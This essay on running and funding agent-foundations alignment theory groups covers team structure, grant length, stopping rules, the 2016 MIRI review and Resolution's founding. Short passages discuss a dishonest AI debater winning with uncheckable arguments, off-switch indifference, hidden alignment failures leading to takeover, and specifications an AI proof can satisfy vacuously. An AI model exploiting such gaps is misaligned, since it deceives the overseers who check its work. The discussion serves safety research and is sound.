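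*Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) combined 104 studies of teams in all kinds of workplaces. A shared vision had the strongest correlation with innovation of any factor examined, at 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). Communication with people outside the team and support for innovation each had a correlation of about 0.47.

A correlation of 0.49 means that differences in vision are associated with about a quarter of the variation in innovation. It doesn't show whether writing a vision statement would help, because the success may have come before the vision. Hülsheger and colleagues also found much stronger relationships when team members rated their own innovation than when someone else did, and a cheerful team may rate itself highly on everything. A high score for shared vision doesn't show that the vision is correct either, since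 six theorists who all believed in the same bad definition would score very well.

In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) estimated the share of authors in leading roles for about 16.4 million papers. A paper with two leaders among five authors scores 0.4. Teams with a low share, which they call tall rather than flat, produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Tall teams also raised the productivity of the people at the top and lowered it for those beneath them. The same person, in a team of the same size, was more likely to do disruptive work when the team was flat.

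Comparing the same people makes this more convincing than a simple correlation. But Xu and colleagues had to infer who led most of the papers, and measures of disruption have the problems that critics found in the research on team size. *Not Just Large* (2026) notes that studies with different definitions of leadership have reached opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation. Xu and colleagues also studied author teams, so applying their finding to a standing group takes some guesswork.

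Still, it suggests watching for groups in which one person thinks of every problem and the others carry out the work. A group of five that works this way is tall, even if its members are informal with each other. A manager can make it flatter by helping each of the five lead on one question, and doesn't need to be an author on any of the papers.

### Research managers in alignment programmes

MATS, the mentoring programme for alignment research, gives its fellows research managers as well as mentors. The mentor is responsible for the scientific direction. The research manager meets fellows regularly, helps them plan, notices when a project has stalled, and deals with practical obstacles, including misunderstandings with the mentor. This helps new researchers whose mentors have only about an hour a week for them.

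If each fellow takes three hours of a manager's time a week, for a meeting, some reading and any follow-up, a manager with 30 hours available could support ten fellows. A programme with 120 fellows, as MATS had in summer 2026, would then need 12 managers. Someone who does Wallis's job also has to read unfinished mathematics closely and try to restate it, which could easily bring the total to six hours per person. That manager could support five people, which is about the size of most existing agent foundations groups.

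A good MATS manager would not necessarily be good at this second job. In a mentoring programme, the mentor usually supplies or approves the question, and the manager helps the fellow make progress on it. Researchers in agent foundations usually get stuck on formulating the question.

### If choosing the question is the research

Many theorists would object to having such a manager. They would say that choosing the question is the research in foundational work, so delegating it gives the most important part to someone less able to do it. The field's history gives them good reason to think so. Garrabrant chose the problem of logical uncertainty and invented the Benford test himself. Haavelmo had worked out his approach before Marschak built a programme around it at Cowles.

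Sequential analysis was also easier to formalize than most questions about agency, because statisticians already agreed on what a test was and how to measure its errors. Wallis could therefore state his conjecture in terms that Wald accepted. Nobody has an equally settled account of what it means for one agent to trust another, so a manager who fixes a definition too early may get years of sound theorems about something other than trust.

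The objection is right that the people who will have to work with a definition should make the final choice. But several people can share the work of choosing a question, as the wartime case shows. Somebody has to take a complaint seriously, write a first version that could turn out to be false, collect the test cases and find the right person to work on it. Wallis and Friedman did all of this without being able to solve the problem, and Wald was then free to change the formulation. A manager can offer drafts in the same way and still leave the final choice to the researchers, provided they can reject the drafts.

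### One leader or two people

A group can give this work to its leading researcher, as Bletchley did with Newman, or to a manager who works beside that researcher, as Wallis worked with Wald.

A leader who does research can judge a half-finished idea quickly and has the group's respect. According to MacTutor's *Max Newman*, Newman was a shrewd judge of mathematicians who, after the war, recruited Turing and several other eminent people to his department at Manchester and looked after them well. But research and management both take up more and more time, as they may have done for Garrabrant at MIRI. Such a leader may also draw everyone into working on the leader's own problem, and junior members will find it hard to say that it isn't worth pursuing.

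A separate manager has the time but may lack the judgement. A theorist who is about to find the right definition and one who will never find it can look the same for a year. A manager who cannot tell them apart will be tempted to ask for weekly plans and countable results, or to replace a hard question with an easier one unrelated to AI. The researchers will then stop bringing their real difficulties to the manager, who will be able to help with little beyond organising meetings.

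For a group of four to six, the most promising arrangement is probably a senior researcher who makes the final decisions on direction and a manager, perhaps half-time, who has done mathematical research and no longer minds if other people prove the theorems. No study has compared the two arrangements in theory groups, so this suggestion rests on the cases above and on Bland and Ruffin's finding about research backgrounds. A half-time manager would cost less than another full-time theorist, and the group could end the arrangement after a year if it didn't help.

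The group can test candidates for research manager cheaply by paying each one to spend a week on a real complaint from someone who works with AI agents. Each candidate would produce two precise versions of the question, a test case that a bad answer would fail, and the name of the person who should work on each version. The group would then show the results to the people named. If one of them calls back two days later with an answer or a much better question, the group should hire the candidate who picked them.

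## How long to wait and how to judge the work

A week may be enough to test a research manager, but a foundational theory group can work well for years without a major result, so a funder who counts only results will learn very slowly whether the group is any good.

Suppose a sound group has a 10% chance of a major result each year and an unsound one has a 2% chance, and a funder starts out thinking the group is equally likely to be either. The chance of three blank years is 0.9³, or about 73%, for a sound group, and 0.98³, or about 94%, for an unsound one. After three blank years, the probability that the group is sound is

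0.73 / (0.73 + 0.94) ≈ 0.44

which is barely below the 0.5 the funder started with. After ten blank years it is about 0.30, and it takes about 26 to fall to 0.10. A success is far more informative. A major result in the fourth year would raise the probability from 0.44 to 0.79.

Few funders can wait 26 years, so they need signs that appear sooner. Suppose a sound group shows some early sign of progress in 60% of years and an unsound one in 30%. If a funder starts out thinking a group is 50% likely to be sound, three years without the sign would lower that to about 16%, and three years with it would raise it to about 89%. These figures are illustrative, and the size of the change depends on the gap between 60% and 30%. If unsound groups learn to produce the sign whenever a funder asks for it, that gap closes and the sign no longer helps funders identify sound groups.

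### How long a grant should last

The best-known evidence for patient funding comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure and gives scientists great freedom to experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder, reviews grants at short intervals, expects results that applicants have defined in advance, and rarely renews grants after failure.

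The study compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished NIH grantees, tracking their work through 2006. By its estimates, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output by 39% and nearly doubled the number of papers in the most-cited 1%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and they were more likely to explore new subjects.

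Hughes picks people it expects to do well, and this alone could produce much of the difference. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to NIH grantees whose records made them likely candidates for a Hughes appointment, and compared how each person's output changed over time. This accounts for differences that show up in a scientist's record, but the Hughes panels may have spotted promise that the record didn't show. An appointment also brings money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of patience.

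Later evidence suggests that a longer grant may do little by itself. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks, and the effects were small. This was a survey, so people might behave differently with real money. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". Theorists on one-year contracts have little reason to believe that, so a five-year grant to their group may not make them bolder.

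Three years seems a reasonable minimum for a first grant to a theory group. Garrabrant's search took 32 months, so with one-year grants he would have faced two renewals before he had his definition. That is only one successful search, and others may take much longer. Hughes could be patient because it had chosen people with excellent records. A funder backing an unknown group takes a bigger risk and should review its work more closely during the grant.

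### If AI might soon take over the research

MIRI closed its agent foundations team mainly because it thought time was too short. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues against this reasoning in a forum post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He expects that AI systems will eventually take over alignment research, or do much of it alongside people. Somebody will then have to decide what the systems work on, and the easiest directions to give them will be those people have already described clearly. So even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could be useful as a prompt. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which problems matter. Nesov adds that his argument does not require slow AI development to be likely.

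A commenter under Nesov's post replied that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from testing existing systems or working on policy, and the commenter doubted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would help a future AI enough to justify that time.

Another risk is that nobody uses the partial work. The people in charge of the AI researchers would have to know about it and trust it enough to give it computing time, and companies may prefer their own ideas. An AI system might also redo three years of human work in an afternoon, or waste effort on a bad definition because people had recommended it.

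Even if the commenter's factor of ten is right, it need not be decisive. Someone who thinks short and long timelines equally likely would expect the research to keep 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 55%, of its value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends this kind of calculation, which considers both how likely each scenario is and how much a strategy would achieve in it. But other work may become more valuable when time is short. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that short timelines are riskier but easier to plan for, because less will have changed. The same person gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. On that forecast, a three-year search has roughly a 70% chance of finishing before full automation.

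Nesov's argument is strong enough to justify some long-term research. It implies that a group's yearly record of failed attempts should also state each open question and the test cases an answer must pass, so that people could hand the problem to an AI system.

### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

Most funders of theory ask experts to judge the work. Open Philanthropy did this unusually thoroughly in 2016, when it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

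MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what an extra researcher might contribute. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei served as technical advisers. MIRI had written up four of the results, and two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

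Before the reviews, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, forecast how the outside reviewers would respond. His forecasts appear in the table beside the verdicts.

| Result | Verdict | Soares's forecast: bad / middling / good |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that can reason about a copy of itself | Technically impressive | 25% / 65% / 10% |
| A theory of approximate answers to hard computations (unfinished draft) | Very mixed | 40% / 35% / 25% |
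| Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims (the coherence paper) | Unimpressed | 20% / 60% / 20% |
| Learning from answers that arrive late (the delays paper) | Unimpressed, with gaps in the proof | 35% / 57% / 8% |
| Logical induction | No outside review, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential | None |

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of the theorem prover thought that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. An expert on probability and computation asked why the properties in the coherence paper were the right ones and wrote that its authors had "no real computer science sensibilities", though this reviewer had not read MIRI's other papers carefully. Another reviewer wanted natural examples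 in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not.

The delays paper did worst with the reviewers. One thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two" and did not expect them to lead to significant further work. Another found several gaps in the proof but suspected they could be repaired. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, and his colleague Jessica Taylor then had to publish clarifications.

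Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was nontrivial but unimpressive, and compared all of it to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year because it was unsure of its own assessment, thought the field needed more people and more varied approaches, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

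MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were "generally negative" and found most of the criticism reasonable, but pointed out that the coherence and delays papers had led directly to logical induction. The reviewer who expected no significant further work from the delays paper was therefore already wrong at the time, because MIRI had found logical induction before Open Philanthropy sent out the papers. Only Dewey and Christiano knew about it.

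In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained that the reviewers had missed the connection between the two papers, neither of which he found compelling on its own. The coherence paper made probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The delays paper made probabilities reflect observed patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π gives a distant digit the same chance of being 3 as of being 5. The simple ways of achieving each property conflicted, and MIRI found logical induction by trying to get both properties at once. Soares had counted the two papers as one result, but Open Philanthropy had them reviewed separately.

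One of Open Philanthropy's advisers came close to seeing this in a review of the coherence paper. The adviser wrote that it was perhaps more interesting that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning and was finding it hard to reconcile the two. The adviser was "not super optimistic", but could imagine something exciting coming of it.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the area by then,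 so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Good Ventures, which funded the grant, lists a further $2,652,500 over two years.

The reviewers judged the papers' difficulty fairly well, since Soares agreed with many of their comments, but some badly misjudged what the papers would lead to. The advisers' doubts about relevance have held up better, because deep learning produced today's most capable systems and Garrabrant and colleagues called their own account impractical.

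The change in 2017 shows how much can depend on a single reader. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm is weaker evidence than it seems if the funder kept looking until it found someone who liked the work. The negative reviews were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, unless they had much more time to talk to the authors. A funder could easily fix part of this by sending related papers to the same reader and paying for an afternoon's conversation with the group.

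### How well experts agree

Experts also disagree more than a funder might hope. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether researchers and AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

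Before discussion, the researchers agreed about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. They then also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. For these pairs, they estimated that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

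The best AI model, Fable 5, judged 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals correctly. Almost every other model scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were then among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, and they gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question in the prompt. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, but there is no sign yet that a funder could rely on an AI model to judge proposals.

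The test has limits for both people and models. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. Experts can also share a mistake, so their agreement does not establish accuracy. All the proposals were for empirical work, and theory may be even harder to judge because its value can depend on a connection nobody has noticed.

Even if agreement did measure accuracy, adding reviewers would help only when each was already fairly accurate. If three independent reviewers are each right 77% of the time, their majority verdict is right 87% of the time, but if each is right 53% of the time, the majority is right only 54% of the time. Reviewers should therefore score the work separately, discuss it, revise their scores and say how confident they are. A funder should treat two groups as tied if their scores are close.

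### Earlier signs of progress

Before the 2016 reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI told Open Philanthropy that progress in the field mainly looks like conceptual clarity. His example was an AI's off switch. People joked that holding the switch might be dangerous. Then the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed it. The proposal failed completely, but it turned the joke into an open problem that a student could work on.

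Yudkowsky also expected useful ideas to have simple cores, so that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would find them obvious. He may well be right, but trivial work looks obvious too, so an assessor needs signs that distinguish useful ideas from trivial ones, and has to know how a group could fake each sign.

If other people adopt a definition, they have found it worth their time. Citations are a slow measure of adoption, especially for small author teams, and friendly groups can trade them. People can also borrow a fashionable term without using the definition behind it. A better test is to ask the group to name one outsider who used the definition to prove or decide something. The assessor can then ask that person whether an older definition would have worked as well.

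Closed questions are easier to check. Soares listed several that MIRI and its collaborators had answered by 2016. One was whether realistic, non-identical agents can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without being exploitable. Another was whether a large class of players can all assign some probability to what the others will actually do. A group can inflate its count by asking easy questions, or by wording a question after it has found the answer. So an assessor should count only questions that someone wrote down beforehand, and give more credit if an outsider wanted the answer.

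A result is more impressive when it shows that two ideas developed for different reasons are equivalent, or are special cases of a third. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published very different-looking definitions of computation, and their equivalence helped convince people that both were right. Garrabrant's condition on gamblers similarly unified two properties. A group could fake this sign by writing one idea in two notations and proving that they match. The assessor should find out who proposed each idea and why, and whether the connection led to a result that neither idea gave alone.

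Counterexamples to a group's own proposals are a good sign because they show that its members are trying to find their own mistakes. The delays paper also gives a counterexample to a standard forecasting method, which combines several experts' predictions and gives the most weight to those with the best records. In outline, suppose someone flips a fair coin, counts the result as a thousand separate outcomes, and reveals them all at the end. If the coin landed heads, an expert who always predicts heads seems to have been right a thousand times. The method then assigns heads a probability close to 1 on the next flip, although that coin is fair too. When an outside reviewer asked why the authors did not simply use this method, Soares could point to the example.

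Soares had a weaker answer when another reviewer suggested that an agent might improve itself one module at a time. He replied that MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it did not help. A dated page with the counterexample would have been more convincing. Groups can fake this sign by inventing weak proposals to knock down. Members should therefore record how likely they think a proposal is to work before they attack it, because a counterexample to an idea they gave a 60% chance is worth far more than one to an idea they gave 5%.

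Experiments that use the theory connect its mathematics to real systems. The adviser who reviewed the coherence paper gave work on Q-learning as an example of the research they hoped to see. Q-learning, a common way to train a system by reward, tends to overestimate how good situations are. Researchers understood this bias, designed a version that corrected it, and found that the new version improved the performance of modern systems. A theory group could do something similar by building a toy system that is bound to behave as the theory predicts. An experiment counts as evidence only if the group wrote down its prediction in advance and a rival explanation would get that prediction wrong. Preferably, someone outside the group should run it. A young group without a settled definition may have nothing to test yet, so a lack of experiments should count only slightly against it in the first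 three years.

Funders should ask for the best example of each of these signs and read it closely, rather than turn the signs into a points system. If they award points, the group will produce many small examples of each.

### A review schedule

A funder could give a group a first grant of three years and review it as follows.

| Time | What the group provides | What the funder decides |
|---|---|---|
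| Start | Its main questions, test cases for any answer, and what would count as a dead end | Whether to fund it for three years |
| 12 months | A record of what it tried, including failures, and its best early sign | How to help, for example by finding a critic or collaborator; the money is safe |
| 24 months | The same, plus a reply to the strongest outside criticism | Which outside reviewers to approach |
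| 30 months | Its best work, with related papers kept together | Whether to renew, fund a smaller group or stop |

The review at 30 months should involve about three outside readers, each with a week to read and time to talk to the group. At least one should know the mathematics well, and at least one should work with current AI systems. If each reader spends 40 hours at $200 an hour, the review costs $24,000. That is 2% of three years' spending for a group that spends $400,000 a year, as Kosoy's did.

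The group should forecast the verdicts beforehand, as Soares did. The readers should make forecasts too, such as the probability that somebody outside the group will build on a result within three years. The funder can check the readers' forecasts at the next review and gradually learn which readers can recognise promising theory and which can only tell whether it was difficult.

### When to stop

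A stopping rule can err by closing a sound group or by keeping an unsound one going. The table compares three rules after three years, using the probabilities from the start of the section and treating the years as independent.

| Rule: stop if there is | Sound groups closed | Unsound groups closed |
|---|---|---|
| No major result | 73% | 94% |
| No early sign in any year | 6% | 34% |
| An early sign in at most one year | 35% | 78% |

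The first rule is a bad choice because it closes nearly three quarters of the sound groups. The choice between the other two depends on how much harm each mistake does. Agent foundations has so few groups that losing a sound one would be serious, which favours the lenient second rule for a first grant. If the funder applies it again after another three years, the two reviews together close about 12% of sound groups and 57% of unsound ones. A funder with many good applicants waiting could reasonably be stricter.

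The funder should not renew at 30 months if the group has shown no early sign of progress and none of the outside readers, after talking to its members, can name anything that people now understand better. The group should also have to explain itself if it reaches what it had itself called a dead end and carries on. There may be a good reason the first time, but if it happens twice, the funder can no longer use the group's stated dead ends to judge the work. The funder should also ask members privately whether they would rather work on something else, and take it seriously if most say yes. They will answer honestly only if they know that doing so won't immediately cost them their salaries.

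Funders rarely write such conditions down, but Open Philanthropy did in 2016. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years and expected to need a clearer case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. It renewed the grant after one year because of the review of logical induction. Responding to new evidence was reasonable, but a funder that changes its conditions should say so, since other groups may be planning around them.

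A funder may also stop funding a group for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, such as a lack of money or a belief that AI will arrive too soon. It should state the reason publicly, because other funders will otherwise assume the research was bad. It should also pay salaries for at least six months after the decision. The members could spend the first month writing up their open questions and failed attempts, and the rest looking for other work.

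## Whether to grow, and what AI mathematicians change

If a theory group does well, somebody will eventually offer it enough money to grow. The best case for accepting comes from Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 to combine many kinds of alignment theory in one large organisation. Four months later, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, which changes what extra people would be useful for.

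### The case for one large organisation

Resolution's seven founders came from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in pure mathematics for Timaeus. They first called the organisation Sequent but changed the name two weeks later because, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a former colleague had just founded a startup with the same name.

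The founders wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, to pay for 40 to 80 staff within two years and for their computing. If the early work succeeded, they wanted to raise at least ten times as much.

Their main argument is that ideas mix faster when researchers work in the same building. For example, some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a judge. A game theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy in such a debate, but the proof is useless if training never produces systems that play that strategy, so someone who studies learning has to find out whether it does. If superintelligence is three years away, two separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months have time for only six exchanges, while colleagues in one building can have one every week.

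Irving gave a real example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. At OpenAI he had hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Theorists can easily describe this problem mathematically, but an experiment revealed it, and Irving says there is still no good solution. The example supports putting theorists near experimenters, though it doesn't show that they also need dozens of other colleagues.

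Sharing costs is a better reason to grow. AI companies may withhold their strongest models for months, and may refuse access to outsiders who lack good security. If adequate security cost $2 million a year, an illustrative figure, an organisation of 60 would pay about $33,000 per person. The same bill would be five times what Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL, spends in a year. Access matters for theorists too, since OpenAI's October results came from a model it had not released.

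Resolution's founders also point out that no existing theory nonprofit has changed how companies train their largest models. But they say alignment had no large theory organisation before theirs, so nobody can tell whether the others lacked this influence because they were small. MIRI's biggest expansion is not encouraging, because much of the money went to a software programme that failed.

### What has happened since the launch

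Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Of the total, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The guaranteed part alone is more than twice what MIRI spent between 2013 and 2024, and would fund 90 groups of CORAL's size for three years if there were 90 people able to lead them.

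Resolution now seems to be growing faster than it first planned. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's advertisement *Operations Staff* describes an organisation "scaling to 60+ staff in six months". If it started with 20 people, for example, it would need to add about three every two weeks. Nobody can work closely with 59 others, so most of the mixing will have to happen within teams and between a few people who know several areas well.

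It can also pay far more than other theory groups. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists pay of $451,000 for a senior engineer who works in person, more than CORAL spends in a year, and $930,000 for the top grade.

By early September, Gillen had announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he was joining with Kaarel Hänni and three former members of MIRI's team, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant. The new team intends to continue in the same spirit, starting with projects on what concepts are, when one agent should trust another, and how to give game theory better foundations. It is about as small as MIRI's team was when it found logical induction, but it no longer has to raise its own money.

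Gillen's recruitment notice is unusually cautious. He worried that work on automating alignment research might also help companies build more capable AI, though his best guess is that Resolution will avoid research that improves general capabilities. He does not want his team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything Resolution does, and he isn't sure how much AI will speed up the team's work.

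### How much independence a federation gives

Resolution tries to keep the advantages of small groups through what it calls a federated structure. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each has substantial freedom over the direction, culture and hiring of one area. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the areas don't need to be the same size and that a few people can be enough for one.

This arrangement lets a small team control its daily work but not its survival. The teams share a budget that for now has one source, Coefficient Giving. If it lost confidence in Resolution, every team would be in trouble at once, even those whose work was going well.

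The agent foundations team has particular reason to worry about this. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, and Gillen thinks his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. MIRI's leaders closed their own agent foundations team over the same concern.

The interviewer asked Irving whether Resolution might one day put everything into a single approach because time was short. He gave three reasons why not. The last dollar spent on a favoured approach usually achieves less than the first dollar spent on another. People will probably still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent system. And researchers work better if they know they won't suddenly lose their resources.

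These are good reasons, but an intention expressed in an interview is not binding. A team joining a large organisation should ask for a written two- or three-year budget and the right to take its unpublished work elsewhere if the organisation drops it. Thornton Fry's fund for exploratory mathematics at Bell Labs served a similar purpose.

### The case for many separate groups

When nobody knows which definitions are right, separate groups can make different mistakes. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of finding a useful definition. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

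Suppose that all ten teams join one organisation and adopt its assumptions, creating a 20% chance of a shared mistake that ruins all of their work. If each team's overall chance of success is still 10%, the probability of at least one success falls to 59%. The organisation could make up the difference if working together raised each team's overall chance to about 12.4%, which seems quite possible. But if the chance of a shared mistake were 40%, no improvement would be enough, since all ten teams would fail at least 40% of the time. So the choice depends heavily on how differently the teams still think after they join.

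Pfau, one of Resolution's founders, makes a related argument about AIs that do research. He says people can trust human science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because each scientist has excellent judgement. If one AI model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research in a field, the same subtle error could appear throughout it without anyone noticing. His argument also counts against gathering human theorists in one place, though less strongly, because people who share an office still differ more than copies of a model do. Even separate small groups may end up with the same opinion if they all ask the same model which definition looks promising.

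Separate groups are also easier to run. One of Resolution's operations jobs, which pays $198,000, includes managing research reviews, team events and outside collaborations. Four people can usually arrange these by talking to each other. They can also abandon a bad definition the day they find a counterexample, without having to explain the change to another division that relies on it.

The main obstacle to having many groups is finding people to lead them. Resolution's founders say that money is hard to spend partly because too few experienced researchers are available to found organisations, and they admit that their own recruitment may make this worse. A federation still needs someone with good judgement to lead each area, but it saves them the time that a founder would spend on fundraising, accounts and employment law. A small group could get most of that saving from an umbrella organisation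 that handles administration and leaves the research alone.

Some benefits of size don't require a merger either. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outsiders and hopes to share its research software with other organisations, though its founders do not yet know how to do this while maintaining the security that AI companies may demand. It publishes results by default, after checking whether they could be misused. A group of five in another city could therefore use Resolution's software, read its results and visit for a month, while keeping its own funder and views.

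Joining a federation looks like a reasonable bet for a team that already exists and trusts its director, but it would be a mistake for the whole field to join one. A funder who supports Resolution generously should also keep a few agent foundations groups that don't depend on it going, preferably including some whose members disagree with it.

### What cheap proofs make scarce

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on about one in eleven. According to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

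Smaller companies sell similar tools. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the startup Axiom. A researcher types a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates it into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and looks for a proof. A separate program then checks every step. Axiom's founding mathematician, Ken Ono, says the system has sometimes settled an open research problem in roughly 24 hours.

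A theory group can now expect answers to many of its precisely stated questions within days. The hard part may therefore be choosing what to state. Resolution's founders write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models do not yet judge such things as well as the best human researchers. Irving wants theorists to spend their time inventing definitions while AI systems working under them suggest conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples.

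Researchers who tried this earlier in the year were less impressed with AI. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, one theorist reported that a colleague tried to hand work to AI models at least once a day. The models sped up coding and were good at finding known facts, and they could sometimes combine a few of those facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

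This evidence is old for such a fast-moving subject. When someone later asked whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, were any better at new theory, the reply was that it was not yet clear, although both had improved at what earlier models could already do fairly well. Since then AI has solved far harder stated problems, but solving a stated problem does not test whether a model can find a new definition. AI models also did poorly in Baig and colleagues' test of research judgement, though it did not cover theory.

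Faster proofs should help with definitions too. During the search for logical induction, an AI system might have told Garrabrant within a day whether many of his failed algorithms could work. But it would have saved him almost no time at the end, when the hard part was noticing the right condition rather than proving that something met it.

However, Garrabrant learned from the failed attempts what a good definition had to do, and someone who leaves those attempts to an AI system and learns only whether each definition failed may learn much less. When an AI system refutes a proposed definition, a member of the group should work through the counterexample by hand and explain it to the others.

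The shortage of good definitions may not last. Resolution's founders argue that anyone who believes in artificial general intelligence must also believe that machines can acquire research taste. Irving expects models to get good at tasks without a clear right answer later than at proofs, but not years later. A group should avoid a ten-year plan that depends on people always being better than models at such tasks.

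### Why checking takes longer

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person has to read that statement and decide whether it matches the claim in the paper's title. If it doesn't, Lean gives no error message, even though the proof establishes a different theorem.

This can easily happen in agent foundations. Suppose a group wants a rule that tells an agent when to trust its successor, and asks an AI system to prove that some rule keeps the agent from ever approving an unsafe successor. A rule that makes the agent reject every successor satisfies the request. Lean would accept the proof, but the group would have learned nothing. The members have to notice that they forgot to require the agent to approve some safe successors, and then ask what else they forgot.

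*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) addresses the wider problem. Irving, who worked on the paper, explains the worry by comparing alignment research with capabilities research. If a company makes a mistake while building a more capable model, it gets a weak model, notices, and tries again, but a mistake about alignment may stay hidden until the system is too capable for people to supervise. In his example, both kinds of research fail 20% of the time, and a capabilities failure loses the company a generation of models, while an alignment failure may let a model take over the world.

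Pfau adds that people can't check only the parts of AI research that need judgement, because every part does. A model that tests a definition also decides which special cases to try, which results to mention and which oddities to ignore. Suppose it makes 200 such choices in a project, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. The chance that all 200 are right is 13%. If a person reviews half of them and catches every error there, that chance rises to 37%.

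He also expects these errors to become more common. People have written many explanations of proofs, so a model can learn what a good explanation looks like. Once models work on mathematics that no person has done, they will have fewer such examples and depend more on human ratings, which are less reliable.

Resolution's answer is to require each claim to survive both an attempt to prove it and an experiment, since one may expose a mistake that the other misses. Its founders also plan to have models from different companies check each other's work. They concede that automation may not succeed in time even with these precautions. An agent foundations group can easily use models from different companies in the same way, but it often has no experiment to run, so its members will have to do more of the checking themselves.

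### A group of five before and after

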